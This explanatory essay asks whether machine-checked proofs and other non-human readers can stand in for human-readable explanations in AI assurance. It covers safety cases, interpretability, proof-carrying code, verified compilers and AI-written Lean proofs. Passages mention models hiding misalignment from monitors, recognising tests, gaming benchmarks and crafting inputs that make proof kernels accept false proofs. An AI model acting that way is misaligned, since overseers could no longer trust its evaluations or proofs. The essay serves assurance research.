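# Can machine-checked explanations replace human-readable ones in AI assurance?

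## What an explanation does in AI assurance, and who reads it

AI assurance means producing and judging evidence that an AI system is safe enough for a given use. Much of its method comes from older safety engineering, particularly the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed, including car making and healthcare. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition from that tradition that requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

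An engineer can usually make the assurance argument for a jet engine comprehensible by writing it well. This may not be possible for AI, because today's leading systems are neural networks, and a complete account of how a large one produces its behaviour may be too long for any person to read. Some researchers therefore propose that a proof checker, an estimation algorithm or another AI model should read it instead. People want explanations for more than one purpose, and how well such a program could replace a human reader depends on the purpose.

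### What assurance rests on now

Developers currently justify trust in their models mostly with evidence of how the models behave. They run a model on test tasks, including some designed to elicit misconduct, monitor it in use, and report the results with an argument about the remaining risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, released in August 2026, is an example of such a write-up. One section covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. A model with wide access to a company's computers might, for instance, alter the results of safety research. Anthropic argues from eight numbered claims that the risk is low. Claim 1 is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks that people use to evaluate and restrain them. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post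 on the forum LessWrong, explains why the argument depends so heavily on this claim. At several later points Anthropic treats not having observed some kind of misalignment as evidence that it is absent, and this inference is sound only if a model could not have concealed it. Anthropic reasons similarly about monitoring, arguing that a model that took harmful actions would probably do so repeatedly, that many of the attempts would happen where monitors operate, and that staff would probably notice at least one in time. Among the limitations of its argument, Anthropic lists that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

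METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as models become more capable.

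Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that a model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to game the benchmark. Cotra also finds companies' published safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove. This is a particular problem for machine checking, because a program can only check an exact claim.

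Feakins and colleagues object on safety engineering grounds. Aircraft makers call a plane safe because of design decisions made throughout development, with testing as one step among many, rather than because it didn't crash in tests. These critics want safety work across the whole life of an AI system, and they do not ask for a look inside the network. Still, an aircraft engineer knows why the wing holds, and behavioural evidence does not provide that kind of knowledge about an AI system.

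### Weights, circuits and faithfulness

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It converts its input into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results to the next layer. Large language models have many billions of weights, and training sets them through a very large number of small adjustments, so nobody chooses them by hand. A developer has every weight on disk and can rerun any computation exactly, but lacks a description of the network at a level where a person could judge it.

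Mechanistic interpretability is a research field that tries to supply such descriptions by working out which internal parts of a network do what. It usually studies circuits, the parts of a network's computation that researchers hold responsible for particular behaviours. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have traced this ability to a circuit of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word of a text to another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this circuit with 18 heads in six functional groups. Researchers often test whether a head belongs in a circuit by activation patching. They run the model on a different sentence, record the head's output and substitute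 it into the run on the original sentence. If the model's answer changes, the head matters to that answer.

Explaining how a very small model handles one sentence pattern involves eighteen attention heads, so a full explanation of a modern system might be very long.

An explanation can also be short and wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation or circuit matches what the network computes. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token (a word or word fragment) just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases, so the label, though easy to read, did not describe what the head did in more than half of them.

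### A correct explanation that nobody can read

Two versions of a device can be equally correct even if one is harder to read. Suppose a hospital device takes a six-digit code representing a patient's weight, age and state of health and returns a dose of some drug. One version computes the dose as half a milligram per kilogram of body weight, up to 50 milligrams. Another looks up the dose in a table with an entry for each of the million possible codes. Both versions return the same dose for every patient.

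The rule is its own explanation and fits on one line. The table is also its own explanation, complete and perfectly faithful, but a person reading one entry a second for eight hours a day would need about 35 days to finish it and would remember almost nothing. A clever reader might notice the rule behind these entries and shorten the account, but another table might have no such rule. If clinicians had chosen each dose separately, the shortest correct account might be nearly as long as the table, because the doses themselves would follow no simple pattern. Better writing would not shorten it, and every one-line summary would be wrong for some patients.

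Neural networks probably lie somewhere between the two versions. They learn general rules in training but also store a great deal of particular detail. It is an open question how much of a large network could be reduced to something readable, and the case for machine readers depends heavily on the answer. If most of it could be, people can keep reading the explanations themselves. Otherwise, they have to choose between a human-readable explanation, which a competent person can read through and judge but which leaves things out, and a machine-checked explanation, where a program checks that it supports a stated claim, whether or not anyone can read it.

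### Four jobs

The hospital might want an explanation of its device to justify a claim, for example that no dose exceeds 50 milligrams. A pharmacist can see this at a glance from the rule. If the explanation is the table, a ten-line program can check every entry in less than a second, and its answer deserves more confidence than that of a person on the thirtieth day of reading. When a machine does the checking, the explanation's length and ugliness hardly matter.

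The checked claim about the table is less useful for prediction. Suppose the hospital opens a ward for newborns, whom the codes do not cover. The rule still yields a dose for them, but a pharmacist who knows why the rule has its form will know to distrust it for a patient of three kilograms. The checked claim doesn't help here because it covers only the million codes. Even within those codes, it predicts only that the dose will not be above 50, so the dose might be 5 or 45. People who deploy AI systems constantly face cases like the newborn ward, since users keep bringing kinds of input that no tester thought of.

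When something goes wrong, people want an explanation that helps them fix it. A failed check often comes with a counterexample, for instance that code 614202 gets 65 milligrams. The engineer can use this to change the entry and then have the program check the table again. But the engineer cannot tell from the counterexample whether 65 was a typing error or the result of a mistaken policy that also produced three thousand doses that are wrong but under the limit.

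Somebody also has to answer for the decision to use the device. If a patient comes to harm, the program's acceptance of the table will answer only one of the inquiry's questions. The inquiry will also need to know why the limit was 50, who decided that the codes captured what matters about a patient, and what the hospital knew it had not checked. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that decision-makers must sufficiently understand a system, and the argument for its safety, before they can be held accountable for deploying it. They propose testing whether decision-makers can reason about the case, explain it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. Decision-makers would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The paper works out such tests for a fictional robotics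 company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. Nobody has taken the tests yet, so it is not known whether they distinguish people who understand the case from people who have only prepared for the test.

Barrett and colleagues also note that, until recently, a good safety case was itself evidence that somebody understood the system, because people had to understand it to write the case. Once AI models draft the documents, a coherent case may exist without anyone having understood the system. The same would hold, perhaps more strongly, for an explanation that one program writes and another checks. A machine check therefore justifies a claim directly, but it helps with prediction, repair and accountability only to the extent that the claim covers them.

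### Three machine readers

A program "reads" an explanation only in the sense that it takes the explanation as input and returns a verdict. The candidates return quite different kinds of verdicts.

A proof checker guarantees that any claim it accepts is true, provided the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim. A formal proof is a sequence of statements in an artificial language, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The checker, whose core is often called a kernel, is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step obeys those rules. A proof is one kind of certificate, which is data supplied with a claim so that an independent program can check the claim more easily than it could establish it from scratch. The pair 89 and 97, for example, is a certificate that 8,633 is not prime, because the checker can multiply them and compare the product with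 8,633. It doesn't matter who found the pair, or how. The guarantee holds however long the proof is, even for the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the proof language it is written in, certified that proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

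The guarantee covers only the statement (or specification), which is the exact claim that the proof establishes. It depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the check to mean what people think it means, such as the checker's own code and the computer it runs on. Checking every entry in the dose table amounts to a proof, but a language model has too many possible inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different ten-token prompts, so a proof about all of them has to use the structure of the network. Neural network verifiers are programs that try to prove, in this way, that a network's outputs satisfy a condition for every input in some region.

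An estimation algorithm returns a number. Suppose another hospital's table breaks the 50-milligram limit, but only for patients in both the heaviest weight class and the most severe infection class, and each class takes up one code in a hundred. An estimator that has this explanation, but no information connecting the two classes, multiplies the shares and estimates that one code in 10,000 breaks the limit, or 100 codes in all. If someone later points out that the classes overlap more than chance would predict, the estimate goes up, and if they coincide completely, the true figure is 10,000 codes. This kind of explanation is called heuristic. It supports a best estimate on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and new information can revise that estimate. The estimate can be badly wrong even if every step was correct, which cannot happen to a sound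 checker with a correct proof. But a heuristic explanation may be available where no proof is. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, sets out to build estimators for neural networks from explanations that humans don't need to understand.

An interpretability agent is an AI model that designs and runs experiments on a neural network, then reports in ordinary language how the network works. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built from the language model Claude Opus 4.1 studies one component of a circuit at a time. In each round it examines the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses to explain them and picks the next experiments. After four or five rounds on average, it produces a short description of what the component does and a summary of the evidence. People can read this report and use it for prediction and repair, so the agent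 is the most helpful candidate for the jobs that a proof checker serves badly. But a fluent report may be false. If an agent investigates a dose table that follows the half-milligram rule except at 40 scattered codes, and it tries 500 codes at random, it has about a 2 percent chance of finding any exception and will most likely report the rule with confidence. The reader has to either judge the experiments or trust the agent.

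Developers could also combine the readers by having an agent search for a proof and a proof checker accept or reject it. People could then accept the proven claim without trusting the agent, but they would still need to know that it was the claim they cared about.

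## Proof-carrying code and certified compilation

In the 1990s, software researchers were already using untrusted programs to search for proofs and small checkers to accept or reject them. They wanted to let outsiders add code to the core of an operating system, where code runs fast but one stray memory access can crash the computer or expose another user's data. Necula and Lee (1996) proposed in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* that outsiders send a proof of safety with their code, and named the combination proof-carrying code.

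### How a program carries its proof

The party that will run the code, the consumer, first publishes a safety policy. It contains the rules of logic that a proof may use, a precondition that lists what the consumer promises about the machine when the code starts, and a condition generator, which turns any program into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program never breaks the policy. The producer, an outsider, writes a program, runs the generator on it, proves the resulting formula and sends the program and proof together. The consumer runs the generator again on the program it received and checks that the proof establishes the formula this produces. If it does, the program can run at full speed without supervision.

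Take a packet filter, a small program that inspects each packet of data arriving from a network and decides whether an application wants it. Suppose the filter needs the packet's port number, which identifies the receiving application. Its position depends on the length of the packet's header, and byte 14 of the packet holds that length. The policy promises that the packet has n bytes, where n is at least 64, and lets the program read byte i only if 0 ≤ i < n. Simplified from one of Necula and Lee's filters, the program might run like this:

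1. Read byte 14 and name its value a.
2. Set k to 4 × (a mod 16) + 16.
3. If k is n or more, reject the packet and stop.
4. Read byte k.
5. Accept or reject the packet according to that byte.

The generator works backwards from the end, computing what must be true before each step for the rest to be safe. Step 5 reads no memory and needs nothing. Step 4 needs 0 ≤ k < n. The program gets past step 3 only when k < n, so the requirement before step 3 is weaker: if k < n, then 0 ≤ k < n. At step 2 the generator replaces k with its formula. Step 1 adds the requirement 0 ≤ 14 < n, and because a packet may contain anything, the rest must hold for every possible a. The complete formula is:

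For every n ≥ 64 and every byte a, 0 ≤ 14 < n, and if 4 × (a mod 16) + 16 < n, then 0 ≤ 4 × (a mod 16) + 16 < n.

The proof is short. 14 is less than n because n is at least 64. The "if" condition gives the upper limit on k, and k cannot be negative because it is a sum of nonnegative numbers.

Suppose the programmer forgets step 3. The formula then has no "if" and requires 4 × (a mod 16) + 16 < n in every case. When a mod 16 is 15, k is 76, and a 64-byte packet has no byte 76. The formula is false, so nobody can prove it, and the consumer will not accept the program.

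An attacker who alters the program in transit can't get an unsafe program accepted. The altered program will almost always yield a different formula, which the old proof doesn't fit. If the attacker also supplies a valid new proof, the altered program is safe too. The consumer therefore doesn't need to check signatures or trust the producer. But the policy covers only memory, so a filter that wrongly rejected every packet would pass.

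### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in the assembly language of the DEC Alpha, a processor of the time, and used a theorem prover to generate the proofs. IP, ARP and TCP in the table are standard network protocols.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
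| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. The prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof without help, and checking the proof took less than a thousandth of that time. Necula and Lee admitted that their prover was a toy, and a programmer sometimes had to supply a fact about arithmetic before it could continue. The checker was about five pages of C, and they said that a programmer who distrusted it could easily write another.

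They tested the filters on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network. Their filters ran about ten times faster than the standard kind, in which an interpreter checks each memory access as it happens. After 1,200 packets, a little over a second of traffic, the TCP filter had saved as much time as it took to check its proof.

These programs were tiny and had no loops. To prove something about a loop, the producer also has to find an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass. Necula and Lee also tried a few programs with loops, but they considered generating proofs automatically one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code* presented the scheme more generally, for any host that runs programs from untrusted sources.

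### What the consumer still trusts

The producer's tools can be arbitrarily complicated because the consumer never runs them. A bug in the prover can only result in no proof or an invalid one, which the checker rejects. For this reason, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. If a model hallucinates a proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. This assumes that the checker works, and checkers have sometimes had faults.

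The 1996 scheme can also fail through its condition generator. If the generator produces too weak a formula, a perfect checker will accept a correct proof of it and let an unsafe program through. For example, sums on a 64-bit processor wrap round to zero when they pass the largest number it can hold. Someone who forgot this when writing the policy might allow a proof that x + 8 is always greater than x, and an attacker could exploit this to reach forbidden memory.

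Andrew Appel's group at Princeton removed the condition generator from the trusted base. Appel led this work from 1999 to 2005, according to Princeton University's project history, *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*. In the foundational version, the consumer defines directly in logic what each machine instruction does and what counts as safe, and the producer must prove the program safe under those definitions. The producer may still use a condition generator as a shortcut, but must prove it valid. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, by Appel, Michael and colleagues, lists what must still be trusted: the logic, the definition of safety and the checker.

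The price is longer and more complicated proofs. That is a good exchange if no person has to read them.

Even then, the definitions describe an idealised processor. Necula and Lee deliberately left out caches, timing and interrupts, which did not matter for their policy. A program could therefore satisfy the policy and still leak a secret through the time it takes to run.

### Three ways to trust a compiler

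Most programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into machine code. A faulty compiler can introduce an error into a program whose source is correct. To guard against this, developers can prove the compiler correct once, check each translation separately, or have the compiler produce a proof with each translation.

*Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, which translates Clight, a large subset of C, into PowerPC assembly code. Leroy used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, both to program the compiler and to prove it correct. The correctness theorem applies to any source program whose meaning is defined throughout its execution. If CompCert translates such a program without reporting an error, the assembly code's observable behavior, such as its inputs, its outputs and whether it ever stops, is one that the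 source program allows. Any safety property proved about the source code therefore holds for the compiled code too.

The theorem gives no guarantee for programs that do something C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. It also allows CompCert to refuse a program, so a compiler that refused every program would satisfy it. It doesn't cover running time or memory use, and it did not cover the steps before Clight or after the assembly code, including the conversion of C text into Clight and the assembler that produces the final file. The theorem only compares the compiled program with its source, so if the source code for the hospital's device computes the wrong dose, the compiled code will compute the same wrong dose.

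Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and a number of ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid constructs without a defined meaning, so each program should give the same result with every correct compiler. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. Any difference meant that at least one compiler had a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

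Csmith also found wrong-code bugs in CompCert, but they were in parts that the proof did not cover, such as the front end, which reads the C source. In the middle of the compiler, which rewrites programs to make them faster, Yang and colleagues found bugs in all the other compilers but none in CompCert. According to their account, quoted in the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), the version of CompCert in development in early 2011 was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

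The proof can rule out every bug in the parts of the compiler it covers, which random tests can't do because they exercise only some of the compiler's behavior. The tests provided evidence about the proof's assumptions, such as whether Leroy's formal definition of C agrees with what other compiler writers understand by C.

Proving a compiler correct takes a lot of work, and developers have to repair the proof whenever they change the code it covers. In translation validation, they leave the compiler unproved and instead run a separate program, called a validator, after each compilation. The validator compares the source with the output and tries to show that they behave alike. If it can't, the developer rejects the output, even though it may be correct. The validator has to be sound, but it can be much simpler than the compiler, and researchers have proved some validators correct.

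A certifying compiler emits a proof with each compiled program, as the code producer does in proof-carrying code. The proof usually shows that the compiled program is safe in some way, such as never misusing memory, but not that it does what the source code specifies.

| Approach | What the proof or check establishes | What users trust | What a change to the compiler requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | Every successful translation preserves behaviour | The language definitions, the proof checker and any unproved parts | Repairing the proof |
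| Translation validation | This output behaves like this source | The language definitions and the validator | Sometimes extending the validator |
| Certifying compiler | This output obeys a safety policy | The policy and the proof checker | Keeping the compiler able to produce proofs |

Regulated industries such as aviation have their own procedures for approving tools like these.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

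If a proof is about the machine code itself, nobody has to trust the compiler. Necula and Lee's filters worked this way, and so do several large projects of 2026. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives the smaller trusted base as one reason for proving claims about finished programs for x86 processors, and gives as another that the same method works for programs in many languages.

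Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's language model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, all of them from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing. A fuzz test is a small program that passes input to part of a library. A fuzzer runs it on enormous numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes, but can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

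The researchers turned each of these tests into an exact claim that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) counts 239 such programs and says the work took a few weeks. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

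*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs come to about 180 million lines. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 17 years to read them. A Russian news item, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or more than 30 lines per instruction.

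The search for proofs also turned up bugs, because a program with a bug may have no proof. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in the XML-reading library libexpat, allowed certain inputs to overflow a region of memory. A proof that depended on such a fix covers only the repaired code.

The guarantee has other limits. It applies only to the 239 test programs, so a library function that none of them calls could still crash. It assumes that the program runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of the RISC-V processor design. Most servers and phones use other processors, so they run different machine code. Some proofs never succeeded. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those targets, the proofs of targets that needed no changes, and trusted components, and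 has invited others to verify the work.

A library that returned wrong answers would still pass if it never crashed. OpenNET reports one case where Claude proved more, namely that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for zlib's data format. Few libraries have such a standard, but nearly any program can be required not to crash.

More ambitious claims need longer specifications. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports proofs, at the level of machine code, of security properties of the reference software for Signal, an encrypted messaging protocol. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. AI agents at Google DeepMind generated about 6.5 million lines of proof in the language Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted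 specifications and processor definitions. With one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, people have far less to review, but the trusted lines would still fill a book of several hundred pages. A mistake in them could leave the software insecure even if every proof is valid.

A proof can also be about something other than the software it is meant to verify. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a formal verification company, discusses an Anthropic engineer who had Claude restate some of Anthropic's software in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider the bugs real and the method useful, but point out that a proof about such a restatement covers only the restatement and doesn't show that it matches the software. Machine-code proofs mostly avoid this problem because they start from the file that the computer runs. Keles (2026), in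 *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is enthusiastic about the field but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is formally verified, partly because people use the term to mean many different things.

### From machine code to learned weights

Much of this would work for neural networks. An untrusted AI model could act as the producer. Defining what the network computes is also fairly easy. A network uses only a few kinds of operation, so a formal definition of them would probably be shorter than one of a modern processor, although it would have to include how the hardware rounds numbers.

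The first difficulty in applying this method to language models is stating the claim formally. The claim that a program reads only inside the packet is a comparison of two numbers in the machine, and the same short policy works for any packet filter. There is no such translation into numbers for the claim that a model does not help anyone make a poison. Anthropic and Theorem could derive their claims from existing tests because a fuzz test has an exact criterion of failure, the crash. Many tests of language models have no exact criterion, so a person or another model judges the answer.

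CompCert has no obvious counterpart for training either. Its theorem guarantees that compiled code preserves the meaning of the source program. Training also turns something people prepared into something a machine runs, but it has no source program. The developer supplies examples and a way of scoring answers, and neither determines what the network should do with an input unlike the examples. This leaves the other two approaches, checking each trained network or supplying a certificate for it, and both need a separately written specification.

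Proofs about networks are also harder to find. The packet filter was easy to prove safe because the proof could rely on step 3, which a programmer had included to keep it safe. Nobody puts such steps into a network. Many networks apply a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and each place they apply it acts like a branch in a program. A thousand such branches allow up to 2^1000 combinations, or about 10^301. Ordinary programs can have as many paths, but programmers usually organise them so that one short argument covers many paths at once. A proof about a network needs similar structure in the weights, and training may not have produced enough of it.

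Necula and Lee noted that inserting an extra check that runs with the program can avoid a difficult proof. This also works for networks. If a network chose the doses for the hospital's device, a line of ordinary code after it could reduce any dose above 50 milligrams to 50. The proof that no dose exceeds the limit would then be trivial and would not involve the weights. But such checks can enforce only properties that simple code can test.

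Proof-carrying code also suits the programs that AI models write. Kleppmann would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it, and would prefer the proven code to handwritten code. Such a proof can justify running the program even if nobody understands the model that wrote it. But the proof provides no evidence about what the model will do when it gives medical advice or operates a company's computers.

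## How proofs of millions of lines are checked, and how checkers have failed

Necula and Lee's program checked proofs of a few hundred bytes. Formal proofs have since grown to millions of lines. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI had written in 11 days. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, with 17 million lines. Confidence in a proof that long has to rest on programs. Alpöge's proof concerns mathematics rather than an AI system, but it is a good test of how far people can rely on a proof they have not read.

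### What the kernel checks

Both of the recent proofs are in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, which means it helps people write formal proofs and checks them. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B", for example, is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. When a proof applies this function to an object, the kernel works out the object's type and accepts the step only if that type is A. Checking a long proof mostly means making very many of these comparisons, although the kernel also has to handle calculations and definitions of new kinds of data.

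People and AI models rarely write proofs in this form. They write source code containing tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this equation". A part of Lean called the elaborator runs these commands and builds the full proof. Nobody has to trust the elaborator, just as nobody had to trust the producer's prover in proof-carrying code.

However, Lean's reference manual warns that tactics, the code that builds proofs, can perform arbitrary actions when they run. A hostile library could take over the computer that compiles it, which would make any later check on that computer meaningless. The manual therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Someone working honestly can rely on the two blue ticks the editor shows beside a finished theorem, but a proof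 like Alpöge's needs a longer procedure.

### From source code to verdict

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, described such a procedure eight days before the Riemann proof appeared, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. Anyone judging a Lean proof, he argued, should ask four questions:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the theorem as mathematicians understand it?
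2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not another that resembles it?
4. Is the proof valid?

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, used these questions as its criteria for certification. The first was unusually easy to answer. Some theorems need thousands of lines just to state, but Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero, except the negative even numbers and 1, has real part 1/2.

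Answering the remaining questions required computers. The MIT mathematician Sutherland (2026) ran a long series of checks with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and published the results on the day of the release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The library has 175,187 modules, or files, averaging about 100 lines each, and all of them compiled without errors. Compiling can need more memory than an ordinary computer has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, where it could not damage his files, and his machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even there, he reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026), the proof took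 nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. The producer of the proof therefore also supplied the computer that checked it, which a strict auditor would want to avoid.

In Lean, an author can declare any statement an axiom, including the theorem that needs proving. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The main Riemann theorem and four related ones used only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these allow a proof to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, to pick an element from anything that is not empty, and to treat equivalent objects as equal. Most mathematicians readily accept such principles. Sutherland also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies, since a doctored Mathlib could have defined "Riemann hypothesis" differently.

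**Exporting the proof.** Next, a tool wrote the finished proof to a 61.6-gigabyte data file, which contains every definition and step in full but no code to run. Any malicious code in Alpöge's source could have run only during compilation, so it cannot affect a checker that reads the file on another computer.

**Matching the statement.** Volunteers wrote a short separate file, the challenge, which imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with a placeholder for the proof. A program named comparator checks that the submitted theorem has the same statement, including the definitions it uses, and relies only on permitted axioms. This catches, for example, a library that defines its own, easier "zeta function" and proves the hypothesis for that. A second program, con-leche, has its own version of the test, and both programs found that the statements matched.

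**Running the kernels.** Several programs then checked the proof itself. The table gives their results as of 22:05 UTC on the day of the release.

| Checker | Language | What it read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | Compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187 |
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | Export | Still running |
| nanoda | Rust | Export | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
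| con-leche | Lean | Export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | Compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only with a higher limit on steps |

Con-leche processed about 7,500 definitions and theorems a second. The older copies of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, that came with Lean had found no error, but they could not give a verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. By the next afternoon, the Lean and Mathlib communities could list the official kernel, con-leche and con-ron among the programs that had checked the export.

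If the exported file contains a valid proof of the right statement, the theorem is true, even if a faulty compiler produced the file or it doesn't correspond to Alpöge's source at all. The challenge does have to be right, but it is far smaller. Sutherland's copy was identical to one that another group had published. The result doesn't depend on trusting Sutherland or the AI agent that helped with the checks, because dozens of people reported compiling the library and getting the same export, and anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can download the files and run con-leche.

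### How a false disproof got through

Some of these precautions were only a few months old. In the summer of 2026, people using AI had found several ways to make Lean accept false proofs.

The best known of these proofs concerned the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has not produced a counterexample. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" made with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker.

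Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. Every statement follows from False, so a kernel with this fault could accept a proof of anything. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), attributes the failure to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel was missing a check in its handling of nested data types, whose definitions refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree defined as a list of smaller trees. Nanoda made that check but lacked a different one, and the proof was constructed so that the old version of nanoda would accept the part the official kernel never inspected. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the report about Lean, so the current version would have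 caught the false proof. De Moura describes the kernel fault as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

The export had given no protection, because the bug was in how the kernel treated the proof data. Some other bugs were less serious because checking an export does protect against them. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin had found a few days earlier with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. It could be exploited only by hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had cruder ways of getting a false proof accepted. The August notes from Lean (2026) list six fixes for definite or possible soundness bugs. Only two of the bugs, including the Collatz one, could affect someone who checked an export with comparator.

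By then a wider hunt was under way. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity, and had found several more programming mistakes. De Moura published a second postmortem, on this hunt, on 24 August. The following month's notes from Lean (2026) describe three more routes to a proof of False, all of which Selsam had reported using OpenAI's internal models:

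- The kernel saved its answers to earlier questions about whether two expressions were equal, and combined them in a way that made later answers depend on the order of the questions.
- One test answered "no" when it should have rejected the input, so the kernel skipped a safeguard.
- A counter in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while a Lean program runs, could overflow and corrupt the data.

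All three bugs needed input constructed for the purpose, and ordinary mathematical work would not have run into them. That is less reassuring for AI assurance, where the author of a proof may be a model whose motives are in question. Alpöge's library was compiled with Lean 4.33.1, and the three fixes are listed for 4.34.0. Unless the developers also added them to the older version, the results of running newer and independent checkers on the export deserve more weight than the original compilation.

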